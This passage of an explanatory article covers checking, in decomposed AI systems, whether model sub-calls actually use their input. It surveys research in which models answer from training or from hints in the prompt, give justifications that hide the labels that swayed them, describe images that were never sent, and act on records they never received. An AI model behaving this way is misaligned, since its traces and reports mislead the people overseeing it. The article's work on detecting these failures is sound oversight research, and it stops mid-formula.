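# Detecting model calls that ignore their inputs in decomposed AI systems

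## Leaf calls, and why a trace does not show that the input was used

A decomposed AI system is a program that splits a task into steps and makes a separate call to an AI model, usually a language model, for each step. A program that answers questions about medical papers might use one call to find the relevant paragraphs and another to judge from them whether the comparison group got a placebo. A call that the program does not split any further is a leaf call, or leaf. Its material is the text, data or image that it receives and should answer from. The trace is the record of what every call received and returned.

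People build decomposed systems partly so that someone can check the work step by step instead of trusting the final answer. This check can fail at a leaf call, because the model can receive a document and answer without using it, relying instead on its training or on a hint in the wording of the request. The trace of that run can be identical to the trace of a run in which the document determined the answer. Detecting these calls requires experiments on the leaf, removing or altering the document and seeing how the answers change.

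### Why build a system out of small calls

Much of the thinking behind decomposed systems comes from Ought, a nonprofit that researched machine learning for reasoning. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer, and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy has the same 15 minutes and then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Factored cognition means breaking hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by workers who never see the whole problem.

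In April 2022 Ought argued that developers should supervise the process a system follows rather than the outcomes it achieves. Under outcome supervision, training adjusts the whole system to raise the score of its final results. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing system in which one of the networks nominally models how the game unfolds. Training tunes all the networks together, so that network need not contain anything a person would recognize as a model of the game. Under process supervision, each component has its own job, and people trust the result because they can reason about the components and how they fit together, as engineers did with the James Webb Space Telescope.

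Ought saw two advantages in systems that do not optimize an outcome score. First, nobody has outcome data for forecasts that run decades ahead, so trust in a system for such tasks has to rest on something else. Second, without an outcome score to optimize, a system has no incentive to game one. Both advantages depend on keeping the opaque part of each component small. Ought did not think this approach was certain to succeed, because computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems that end-to-end training later replaced.

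Engineers have long vouched for complicated machines when they could divide them into parts, each with a description short enough to hold in mind and accurate enough to rely on. A leaf in a paper-reading program might be described as "reads the paragraph and reports whether the trial had a placebo". That description is short, but its accuracy is much harder to establish, because the leaf is itself a large trained neural network that does not divide into parts of that kind.

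Decomposition has since spread well beyond Ought. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model itself decides how to split a long input and launches the sub-calls. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into tiny steps. This requires that, at each step, the model is likely to produce a correct answer and no wrong answer is more likely.

### One run of the placebo program

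*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of this kind, built at Ought for Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. The program takes the full text of a randomized trial, in which participants are assigned by chance to groups called arms. It has to report whether the trial used a placebo, a dummy treatment meant to keep participants from knowing which arm they are in, and if so, what the placebo was. The decomposed program classified 98% of held-out trials correctly, compared with 71% for a baseline that picked the most relevant paragraph and then put the question to a single model call.

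Their sample run concerns a trial that assigned communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to an antibiotic, azithromycin, or to a placebo. In simplified form it goes like this:

| Step | What the step received | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Rank paragraphs (leaf) | Paragraphs 7 and 12, and the question which one better identifies the trial arms | Paragraph 12 |
| Name the arms (leaf) | The top-ranked paragraphs | Azithromycin, Placebo |
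| Describe the arms (leaves) | Paragraphs ranked for each arm | One arm got azithromycin; the other got the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle |
| Does any arm look like a placebo? (leaf) | The arms' names and descriptions | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? (leaf) | A follow-up to the previous question | Yes |
| Verdict from the arms (code) | The two answers above | Unclear |
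| Was there a placebo, going by one paragraph? (leaf) | A paragraph on the placebo's contents and its identical label | Yes |
| Combine all verdicts (code) | The paragraph answers and the arms verdict | Yes |

The final answer in this run is right. Reppert and colleagues made a trace viewer, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), to inspect runs like it. For each recorded function, ICE stores the inputs (including prompts and settings), the outputs and the intermediate values. It shows the calls as a tree that a developer can click through. In the simplest example from Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, the tree has two nodes, one for the program's own function and one for the model call, and clicking the second shows the exact prompt.

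This record is complete for the steps that ordinary code carries out. Anyone can read the rule that turns "participants could tell" into "unclear" and confirm that the program applied it. For a leaf call, the record contains only the text that went in and the text that came out.

A model can do a lot of computation behind that boundary. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, adapted a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to measure the longest chain of operations a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard model, the length is roughly the number of layers times (4⌈log₂ *h*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17), where *h* is the width of the model's internal state and *n* is the length of the text in tokens, the word fragments that models work with. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens can therefore perform about 60 × (52 + 17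 + 17) = 5,160 operations in sequence before it produces a token. This figure is an upper limit on the length of a hidden chain of computation and doesn't show whether the model used the document in that computation.

One row of the table looks wrong because the leaf call returned that participants could tell which arm they were in, even though its input stated that the placebo came in an identical bottle. Reppert and colleagues reviewed the traces and saw that whenever the program tentatively identified a placebo arm, the follow-up leaf call returned that participants might be able to tell, so this branch of the program always ended in "unclear". Almost all of the improvement over the baseline came from the other branch, which applies the question to each paragraph separately.

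One would expect a leaf that ignored the descriptions to give the same answer trial after trial. A leaf that read them but was too cautious might do the same, and the prompt had told the model to err on the side of caution. The trace cannot show which happened, because it records only the description and the answer.

This fault was noticed because the answer clashed with the input. The same is true of a failure in *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the recursive system above. On a task of finding one planted item in a long text, sub-calls returned mathematical and physical constants from the model's training instead of searching the text, and these wrong answers were easy to notice. If Ought's follow-up leaf had always answered "no, participants could not tell", it would have been correct for any trial with a convincing placebo, and nobody would have had much reason to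 check it. Similarly, the prompt for the leaf that judged whether any arm looked like a placebo listed the second arm under the name "Placebo". The leaf could have answered yes from the name alone, and the trace would have been the same.

### Input dependence, correctness and explanation

The property in question needs a definition. Write *x* for the material, *c* for everything else in the call (instructions, question, settings), and P(*y* | *x*, *c*) for the probability that the leaf returns the answer *y*. The leaf has input dependence if changing the material from *x* to some other *x′*, with *c* fixed, changes the distribution of its answers:

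P(*y* | *x*, *c*) ≠ P(*y* | *x′*, *c*) for at least one answer *y*.

The definition compares distributions because model outputs are usually somewhat random. The same call on the same material can produce two different answers, so one changed answer proves little. The definition also compares what the leaf does with what it would have done given other material, so reading a single run, however closely, cannot show that the leaf used the evidence. A leaf can meet the definition just because its answers shift with the length of the document, so input dependence is necessary but not sufficient for using the evidence properly.

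A correct answer does not show that a leaf used its input. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. In one example, a system is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested for support. A leaf can also depend completely on its document and still be wrong, if it copies an error from it.

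A plausible explanation in the trace does not show that the input was used either. Several prompts in the placebo program ask the model to give its reasoning before it answers, and the trace records this reasoning, which seems to connect the input to the answer. Reppert and colleagues note that nobody can verify that reasoning written this way was causally necessary for the answer that follows it. They contrast it with a setup in which a second call receives the written reasoning and has no other information from which it could solve the task directly. That condition is hard to meet because a model always has what it learned in training.

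Citations are a brief form of explanation, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how weakly they can be connected to an answer. A 7-billion-parameter model, asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again, with the Ledger article still available. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the plot summary. Across three Wikipedia-based question sets, the citations for between 9% and 15% of the model's claims moved to the passage with the planted words. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, about 3% did. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better in an experiment large enough to detect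 a change of about seven percentage points.

The experiment undermines the citation as a record of where the answer came from, which is the kind of record someone reading a trace would want. It does not show that the model answered from memory, and the model may well have read the Ledger article both times.

### An invented leaf that reads on 60% of its calls

A hypothetical example shows how little this kind of fault can reduce accuracy. Suppose a leaf call receives the methods section of a trial and has to determine whether the trial used a placebo, as 80% of the trials in the collection did. On 60% of calls, the leaf uses the section and answers correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. On the other 40%, it answers yes regardless of what the section contains.

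The faulty leaf's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a leaf that always reads its input. On a test set of 48 trials, the number Reppert and colleagues used to score placebo classification, the faulty leaf would make about five mistakes and the sound one about two, a difference from which few developers would draw any conclusion.

If someone edits the documents so that each describes an open-label trial, where everyone knows who gets which treatment and there is no placebo, the sound leaf is still right 95% of the time. The faulty leaf can be right only when it reads the document, which it does 60% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%.

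Let *r* be the share of calls on which the leaf reads the document, *a* its accuracy when it does, and *b* the share of trials for which yes is correct. The faulty leaf's ordinary accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, which is (1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*) lower than the sound leaf's. Here the difference is 0.4 × 0.15, or 6 points. On the edited documents it is (1 − *r*)*a*, or 38 points. Ordinary accuracy reveals the fault only to the extent that reading is more accurate than always answering yes on the collection at hand. If 95% of the trials had used a placebo, the two leaves would have had the same ordinary accuracy.

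The faulty leaf's answers do depend on its input. It returns yes for 97% of documents that describe a placebo and 43% of those that describe an open-label trial, a gap of 54 points, compared with 90 for the sound leaf. A test that checks only whether the answers depend on the input would therefore miss the problem, so the test has to measure how much they change.

Taking the majority answer from repeated calls does not reliably fix this either. When the model reads the input on 60% of calls, voting works because the correct answer for an open-label trial, "no", still comes up 57% of the time. At 50%, "no" comes up only 47.5% of the time, so the wrong answer is more likely and adding votes increases its chance of winning. This violates the million-step system's requirement that the correct answer be the more likely one.

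### What the checker approves

A person checking a trace reviews one step at a time. For example, they might see a paragraph about identically labeled bottles and the answer that the trial used a placebo. They can reasonably approve the step because the paragraph seems to support the answer, but their approval doesn't show whether the model used the paragraph to produce it.

People are not especially good even at judging whether evidence supports a claim. Ought (2020) had participants evaluate arguments about film reviews one step at a time, each seeing a claim and the quotations or subclaims offered for it. Under one scoring method, nine arguments for false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Participants also tended to believe the claims. For most steps, they rated the claim more than 50% likely to be true on average, even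 where the expert who wrote it had made it false. The experiment was exploratory and its scores varied a lot with the settings, but a tendency to believe claims is a problem for anyone checking for missing evidence.

Showing reviewers more of the process has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors in the ordinary step-by-step display. A redesigned display, which stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Reviewers who checked only an agent's output judged its work correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. Reviewers who had a workflow view and combined output checks,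 workflow checks and cross-checking judged it correctly in 11 of 13. The numbers are small, but the direction is believable, and most of the participants who caught the errors in the two hardest-to-judge tasks credited the workflow view. Even with that view, a reviewer would find no error if a leaf skipped its paragraph and happened to be right.

A perfect checker, one who reads every methods section and approves exactly the correct answers, would approve 89% of the invented leaf's steps. Of those approvals, 0.32 / 0.89, or 36%, would go to calls on which the leaf did not read its input. Each approval is correct, but together they can mislead a checker who treats them as grounds for trusting the leaf with the next batch of papers. If that batch comes from a field where only 20% of trials use a placebo, the leaf's accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 65%, while a leaf that always reads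 stays at 95%.

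## How a call answers without its material: priors, memorized patterns and framing cues

The invented placebo leaf answered yes on 40% of its calls, whatever the methods section contained. A real model that ignores the methods section may instead rely on having learned that most trials use a placebo, on recognizing this particular trial, or on a hint in the request, such as the name "Placebo" in a list of arms. In programs that look up their own documents, the model may also find the right document but never open it.

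### When the document contradicts what the model learned

A leaf's prior is the answer the model would give from its training alone. The model falls back on this prior most easily when it already has a firm answer to the question. The resulting answer is fluent and specific, and it may well be true of the world but wrong about the document.

Estimates of how often models stick to their own answer when a passage contradicts it vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

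The proposed explanation is that swapping one name leaves other details that still fit the original person, which gives the model reason to distrust the passage. A passage written from scratch has no such mismatch. This seems plausible, but it rests on a comparison of the two earlier studies. Jeripity Venkata directly tested two other influences: whether the model had already committed to an answer, and which source the prompt told it to use. The material was a single sentence asserting a wrong answer to a question such as who directed a certain film. The table gives the share of cases where each model adopted the wrong answer.

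| Model | Sentence shown alone | Shown after the model had given its own answer | Shown with an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last covers 100. In the middle column, the model's own answer appeared as its previous turn in the conversation, and the prompt introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed. DeepSeek chose neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in that column. Models adopted the wrong answer less often on well-known subjects. Claude did so for 95% of the most obscure third of the questions and 72% of the most popular third. Simply telling a model what it had said earlier had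 much less effect on some models, and GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time.

All five models almost always answered only from the document when the prompt told them to. A leaf that starts with an empty conversation and that instruction is therefore likely to use its document. This is less likely if the leaf inherits the conversation in which the model drafted an answer, and a developer might naturally build a step that checks a draft against its source this way.

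These results come from material that states the answer outright, but many leaves have to infer something. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests inference from premises that may contradict what the model knows. One example question is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside one learned fact, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris. An instruction to ignore all prior knowledge would make the question unanswerable.

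The main test used yes-or-no questions about causes. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right 90% to 100% of the time. When it added something new, such as a claim that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

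A score of 50% does not mean that the models ignored the premise every time. If memory gave the wrong answer to every contradicting question, a model that relied on memory alone would have scored near zero, and Yamin and colleagues describe answers that sometimes followed the stored fact and sometimes the supplied one. Some of the questions are also debatable. One gives the premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth, and a careful person might hesitate over that too. Still, the gap between scores with contradicting and agreeing premises is large, and it appeared in a reasoning model as well as an older one.

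The length of the material matters too. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions to which the model always gave the same answer. They supplied a passage that either agreed or disagreed with that answer and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text, up to roughly 30,000 tokens for Mistral and 120,000 for Llama. Both models reproduced the passage's answer more often when it agreed with their own. For Llama the gap reached 10 points, and as the text grew longer, more of its answers to disagreeing passages came from the prior. The effect may differ in size in larger and newer models, but its direction favors giving a leaf the relevant paragraph instead of the whole paper.

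A call that answers from priors is hardest to notice when its material reports something typical, such as a doctor prescribing the standard drug for a patient's condition.

### Recognizing the document or the problem

A model can also respond to a particular text because it saw that text, or a near copy, in training. A title, an identifier or the opening lines of a famous problem may trigger the response.

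Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, measured how much recognizing a trial contributes to a model's classification of its abstract. The models classified 250 randomized cancer trials, published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023, as positive if they met their primary endpoint (the main outcome a trial sets out to test) and as negative otherwise. They received the full title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI, a string that identifies a publication. Two further versions changed the abstract as little as possible to reverse its result, and one of these included the original DOI. The table shows accuracy, with the last two rows scored against the reversed result.

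| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Always answering "positive" would have been correct for 58.4% of the trials, so the DOI helped the models, but not much. Only GPT-5.2 clearly beat that baseline, since the confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude extend down to 57%.

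The title is a better source of clues to the result. Only 13 of the 250 titles needed editing when the result changed, so few can have stated it. The models must have picked up hints from the wording or recognized the trials, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

When the abstract reported a result, the models followed it, even if it was false. Adding the original DOI lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about one percentage point each, which is only a few trials. All three models did about as well on the reversed abstracts as on the originals, or slightly better, perhaps because the edited sentences stated the outcome more plainly. These results are encouraging for leaves of this type, but abstracts are a favorable case because they normally state their main result explicitly.

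A model is more likely to answer from memory when the text poses a famous problem. In one well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If a prompt changes only the boat, making it big enough for everything, the answer is a single crossing, but a model that recites the classic solution will describe seven crossings and explain each one.

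Several groups have tested models on altered problems of this sort. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. All the models did much better on the original, harder puzzles, and some of their wrong answers to the easy versions matched the original solution almost exactly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations, where they often reproduced a memorized solution or rationale that no longer fitted.

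*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) used more recent models and added a check for memorization. Nine models answered 84.9% of genuine riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of look-alikes whose answer is the literal, obvious one. On about half of the look-alikes, the models reasoned as if there were a trick. When shown the first 40% of each genuine riddle, models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The models that remembered more riddles also solved more of them.

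The gap is smaller for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, averaged 91% over both kinds. The overall averages imply that the two kinds were equally common, so it must have answered at least about 82% of the look-alikes correctly. Memorized answers are therefore less of a problem for this model, though its remaining mistakes would be just as hard to see in a trace.

Recitation is dangerous in a leaf when a familiar text contains something unfamiliar, such as a standard software license with one changed clause. The recited answer is usually complete and well organized, because someone wrote it carefully for the original. It would also be correct for an unaltered license, so a test set of unaltered licenses would never expose the recitation.

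### Labels, dates and earlier scores

A framing cue is a feature of the request, such as a label, title or earlier score, that suggests an answer without being evidence for it. The clearest experiments on these cues test model judges, which are calls that score a text or choose the better of two. Decomposed systems use judges to select among drafts and to decide when a draft is good enough.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of explanatory answers from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it carried the new date and in 42% when it carried the old one, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift on the answers was 16 points.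 On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. GPT-4o also preferred an "expert" to an "unknown" source by 18 points. The judges had to justify each choice in writing, and none of the justifications mentioned a label.

A larger follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Averaged over everything, the shift was about 18 points for explanations and 23 for stories. The justifications mentioned the label in 10% and 2% of cases respectively. Some of the individual results are much larger:

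| Judge and label | Texts | Verdict shift | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, date | Explanations | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, date | Explanations | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity | Explanations | −3 points | 46% |

The last row has a high rate of mentions and almost no shift, so the presence or absence of a mention is a poor guide to whether the label shifted the verdicts. Gender had little effect on any of the judges. However, the verdict shift is a net figure, so a small value does not prove that the label changed nothing. If swapping the labels moves ten choices toward the first text and ten others away from it, the shift is zero.

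Marking down a scientific explanation because it is from 1950 can be defended, since it may be out of date. Doing the same to a short story is harder to defend, especially when the judge gives some other reason for its choice. The judges in both experiments are also old models, so their exact rates are not reliable estimates for current ones.

Of the framing cues, an earlier score is the one a decomposed system is most likely to produce by itself, since this happens whenever one judge's output ends up in the next judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision, gave the attempt number, and included a "prior score" drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the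 eight models gave lower scores on average in that condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the texts 0.71 lower and accepted 22 percentage points fewer of them, while GPT-4.1 scored them 0.41 lower and accepted 14 points fewer. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

The presence of the note seems to matter more than the number in it. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when the note appeared, and the drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also gave the attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score.

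The same group then tested GPT-4.1 on real messages from a compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no metadata and 11.3% when the prompt included the earlier wrong label, which is 48% fewer corrections. The classifier had labeled another 219 messages correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of them right without metadata, but when the researchers inserted a wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

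Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and metadata removed the average loss of accuracy on the correctly labeled messages, although the model still adopted the wrong label in 7 of 163 cases that it had otherwise got right. The same warning did not reduce the drop in score when the model had to score a summary. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

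Framing cues distort answers most when the right answer is hard to determine. Kapetanovic's group found almost no average effect on code review and much larger effects on summaries, factual answers and creative writing. For a decent summary, 3.8 and 4.2 both look like reasonable scores. Adding a second judge to check the first helps little if the second can see the first one's verdict.

### Material that a program fetches and does not use

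In the cases so far, the material was in the prompt. Some systems instead let the model decide what to look up. The trace may then show the model searching for the right document but not using its contents afterward.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents, which are models that choose their own tool calls, on tasks from eight scientific domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgment in the agents' traces and link each one to the steps it informed. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of a sample of these annotations. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence that no later step used.

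In one example, an agent had to identify a compound from its spectra. It requested the possible structures for the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20 candidates, one of which was correct. The agent wrote that it would go back to the list and focus on the candidates with methyl ester groups. It then tried structures one by one, but according to the annotation, these were guesses rather than candidates from the list. A reader who saw only the agent's plan would have thought it was using the evidence.

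The 68% figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that went unused. Longer traces have more chances to include one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, made the most tool calls and had the highest rate, 81%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was also higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and an unused directory listing in a routine workflow does no harm. Annotators working from text can also miss an influence that the agent never wrote down. Still, the figure shows that a tool call in a trace is weak evidence that its result mattered.

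Roh and Han (2026) measure this more cleanly in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*. Their agents answered questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Searches returned only short snippets, and reading a full passage took a separate call. With GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting, the agent answered without opening a passage on 215, 261 and 617 of 1,000 questions in three datasets. In the first, HotpotQA, 58% of those answers were still correct, whether from the snippets or from memory. When the program required the agent to read a passage before answering, accuracy on the questions where it had skipped reading rose by 15 to 20 points.

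Gemini 2.5 Flash answered without reading its material more often with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens than with none. The rate rose by 6, 25 and 43 percentage points on the three datasets, and the model got fewer questions right.

In another variation, the program silently pasted the top-ranked passage into the conversation instead of requiring the agent to open it. Over all 1,000 questions per dataset, this changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points, while requiring the agent to read the passage raised it by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4. A follow-up suggests that part of the difference comes from the agent issuing the read call itself, though Roh and Han do not consider this explanation settled. For someone building leaves, this implies that giving a model the right text may help less than expected.

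This route is the only one that a trace can partly reveal, since anyone can count read calls. But the count can include calls that never returned the material. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases in which a record determined whether they should act. When the researchers made that record unavailable, the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. Of those 66 runs, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied the record, so a trace listing only tool names would not have shown that the record was missing.

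### Several routes in one call

A single request can give the model several of these sources at once. Suppose a leaf must decide whether a cancer trial succeeded, and it receives the abstract, the title, the DOI and a verdict from an earlier screening step. Most published trials in the collection are positive, the title sounds optimistic, the model may remember the trial, and the screening step returned "positive". Deleting the DOI would remove only one of these sources.

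Priors, memorized patterns and framing cues can also reinforce one another. When GPT-4.1 rechecked the misclassified compliance messages without seeing any earlier label, it made the same mistake as the original classifier 65.8% of the time. Something in the messages, or in what both models had learned, already favored the wrong category. Showing it the original classifier's label raised the figure to 81.5%. When the prompt told Llama 4 Maverick to use its own knowledge, it still followed the document's contradicting sentence for 56% of the most obscure subjects but 27% of the best known. Both the instruction and a stronger prior made it less likely to follow the document.

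As with the invented placebo leaf, the answers don't reveal whether a leaf call used its material when that material supports what the model would have said anyway. Only cases where the material contradicts the model's default answer can help estimate how often the call uses its material, and an ordinary collection may contain few of them.

On the cancer trials, Gemini 3 Flash was right 96% of the time with the title and abstract, and 88% with the title alone. A leaf that read the abstract on half of its calls and went by the title on the rest would score 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 92%. In a sample of 50 trials, that is two more mistakes than Gemini would make with the full abstract. When the results in the abstracts were reversed and the titles kept the same, Gemini scored 98%, so it was reading the abstracts, at least for this task. The title alone would give the right answer on only 12%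 of the reversed trials, so the leaf that read half of its abstracts would score about 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 55%.

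## Ablation: taking the material away

Ablation means removing a leaf's material and running the leaf again. It is the most direct way to find out what the leaf would answer without that material. For the placebo leaf, this means leaving out the methods section and still asking whether the trial used a placebo. If the leaf still answers, the answer must come from its training or from something else in the prompt.

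### Running an ablation

1. Take the exact prompt of a call from the trace, along with the model version and settings, and mark which part of it is material.
2. Remove that part and leave everything else as it was, including titles, labels and earlier scores.
3. Run the call again, preferably several times, on a set of cases with known and differing correct answers.
4. Compare the answers with and without the material case by case, and then compare the two accuracies.

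There are at least four ways to remove a methods section, and they test slightly different things.

| Version | What the placebo leaf receives | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted slot | The question, with no heading and no text | The question may refer to a section that is not there |
| Empty slot | The heading "Methods section" with nothing under it | The heading still implies that a section exists |
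| Filler | The heading and a few hundred meaningless words | The length and layout stay the same, but the model may treat the words as evidence |
| Announced removal | A note that the section is missing, then the question | The model learns something that it would not know in ordinary use |

The empty slot matches a common fault in decomposed systems, in which an earlier step returns nothing and the program inserts that empty result into the next prompt. Later experiments on agents' memory include both emptied and filler text. A developer can also remove only the sentences that contain the evidence, but that is a withdrawal, which belongs with the counterfactual edits.

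The result of an ablation also depends on what stays in the prompt. Windisch's title-only test removed the abstract, and the models could still classify most of the cancer trials correctly from the title alone.

The output format also affects the result. A leaf that may return only "yes" or "no" cannot report that its section is missing, so it will answer every time. If the format allows free text, the ablation measures both how often the leaf answers and how often those answers are right.

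### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on models that accept images. They wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, license plates and floor plans, and sent each question without a picture. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They counted a response that did neither as a mirage, meaning that the model had described an image it never received.

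The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified the tissue it named. Someone who saw both responses would know that something was wrong, but a trace normally holds only one.

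A developer cannot assume that a leaf without its material will report nothing unusual. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of nonexistent medical image, diseases clearly outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. The diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

Common prompt instructions raised the mirage rate. When the prompt told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Saying that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Many leaf prompts contain similar lines, because telling a model to answer from the section below is a sensible precaution when that section is present.

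Something similar happens with text. *Beyond Facts* (2025) includes tasks in which part of the request is missing. When models were asked to judge how well a response used an article to answer a query, they often assumed the missing part was there and judged how well the response summarized the article instead. In another task, models sometimes invented the missing article, and only some of those responses acknowledged that it was hypothetical.

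Newer models are better at noticing that an input is missing. Anthropic tested its models on 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders and another 500 that required tools the model did not have. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing input on 93.8% of the first set and 84.8% of the second. On the second set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 35.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a further improvement on earlier models. But even at 93.8%, Mythos Preview invented the input on about one prompt in sixteen, which is a lot for a program that makes thousands of calls.

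### Why training leaves this gap

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Standard training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct answer *A*, given an image *V* and a question *Q*. The best possible model that ignores the image has a loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) only slightly higher than the best possible model that uses it. The difference is

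*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

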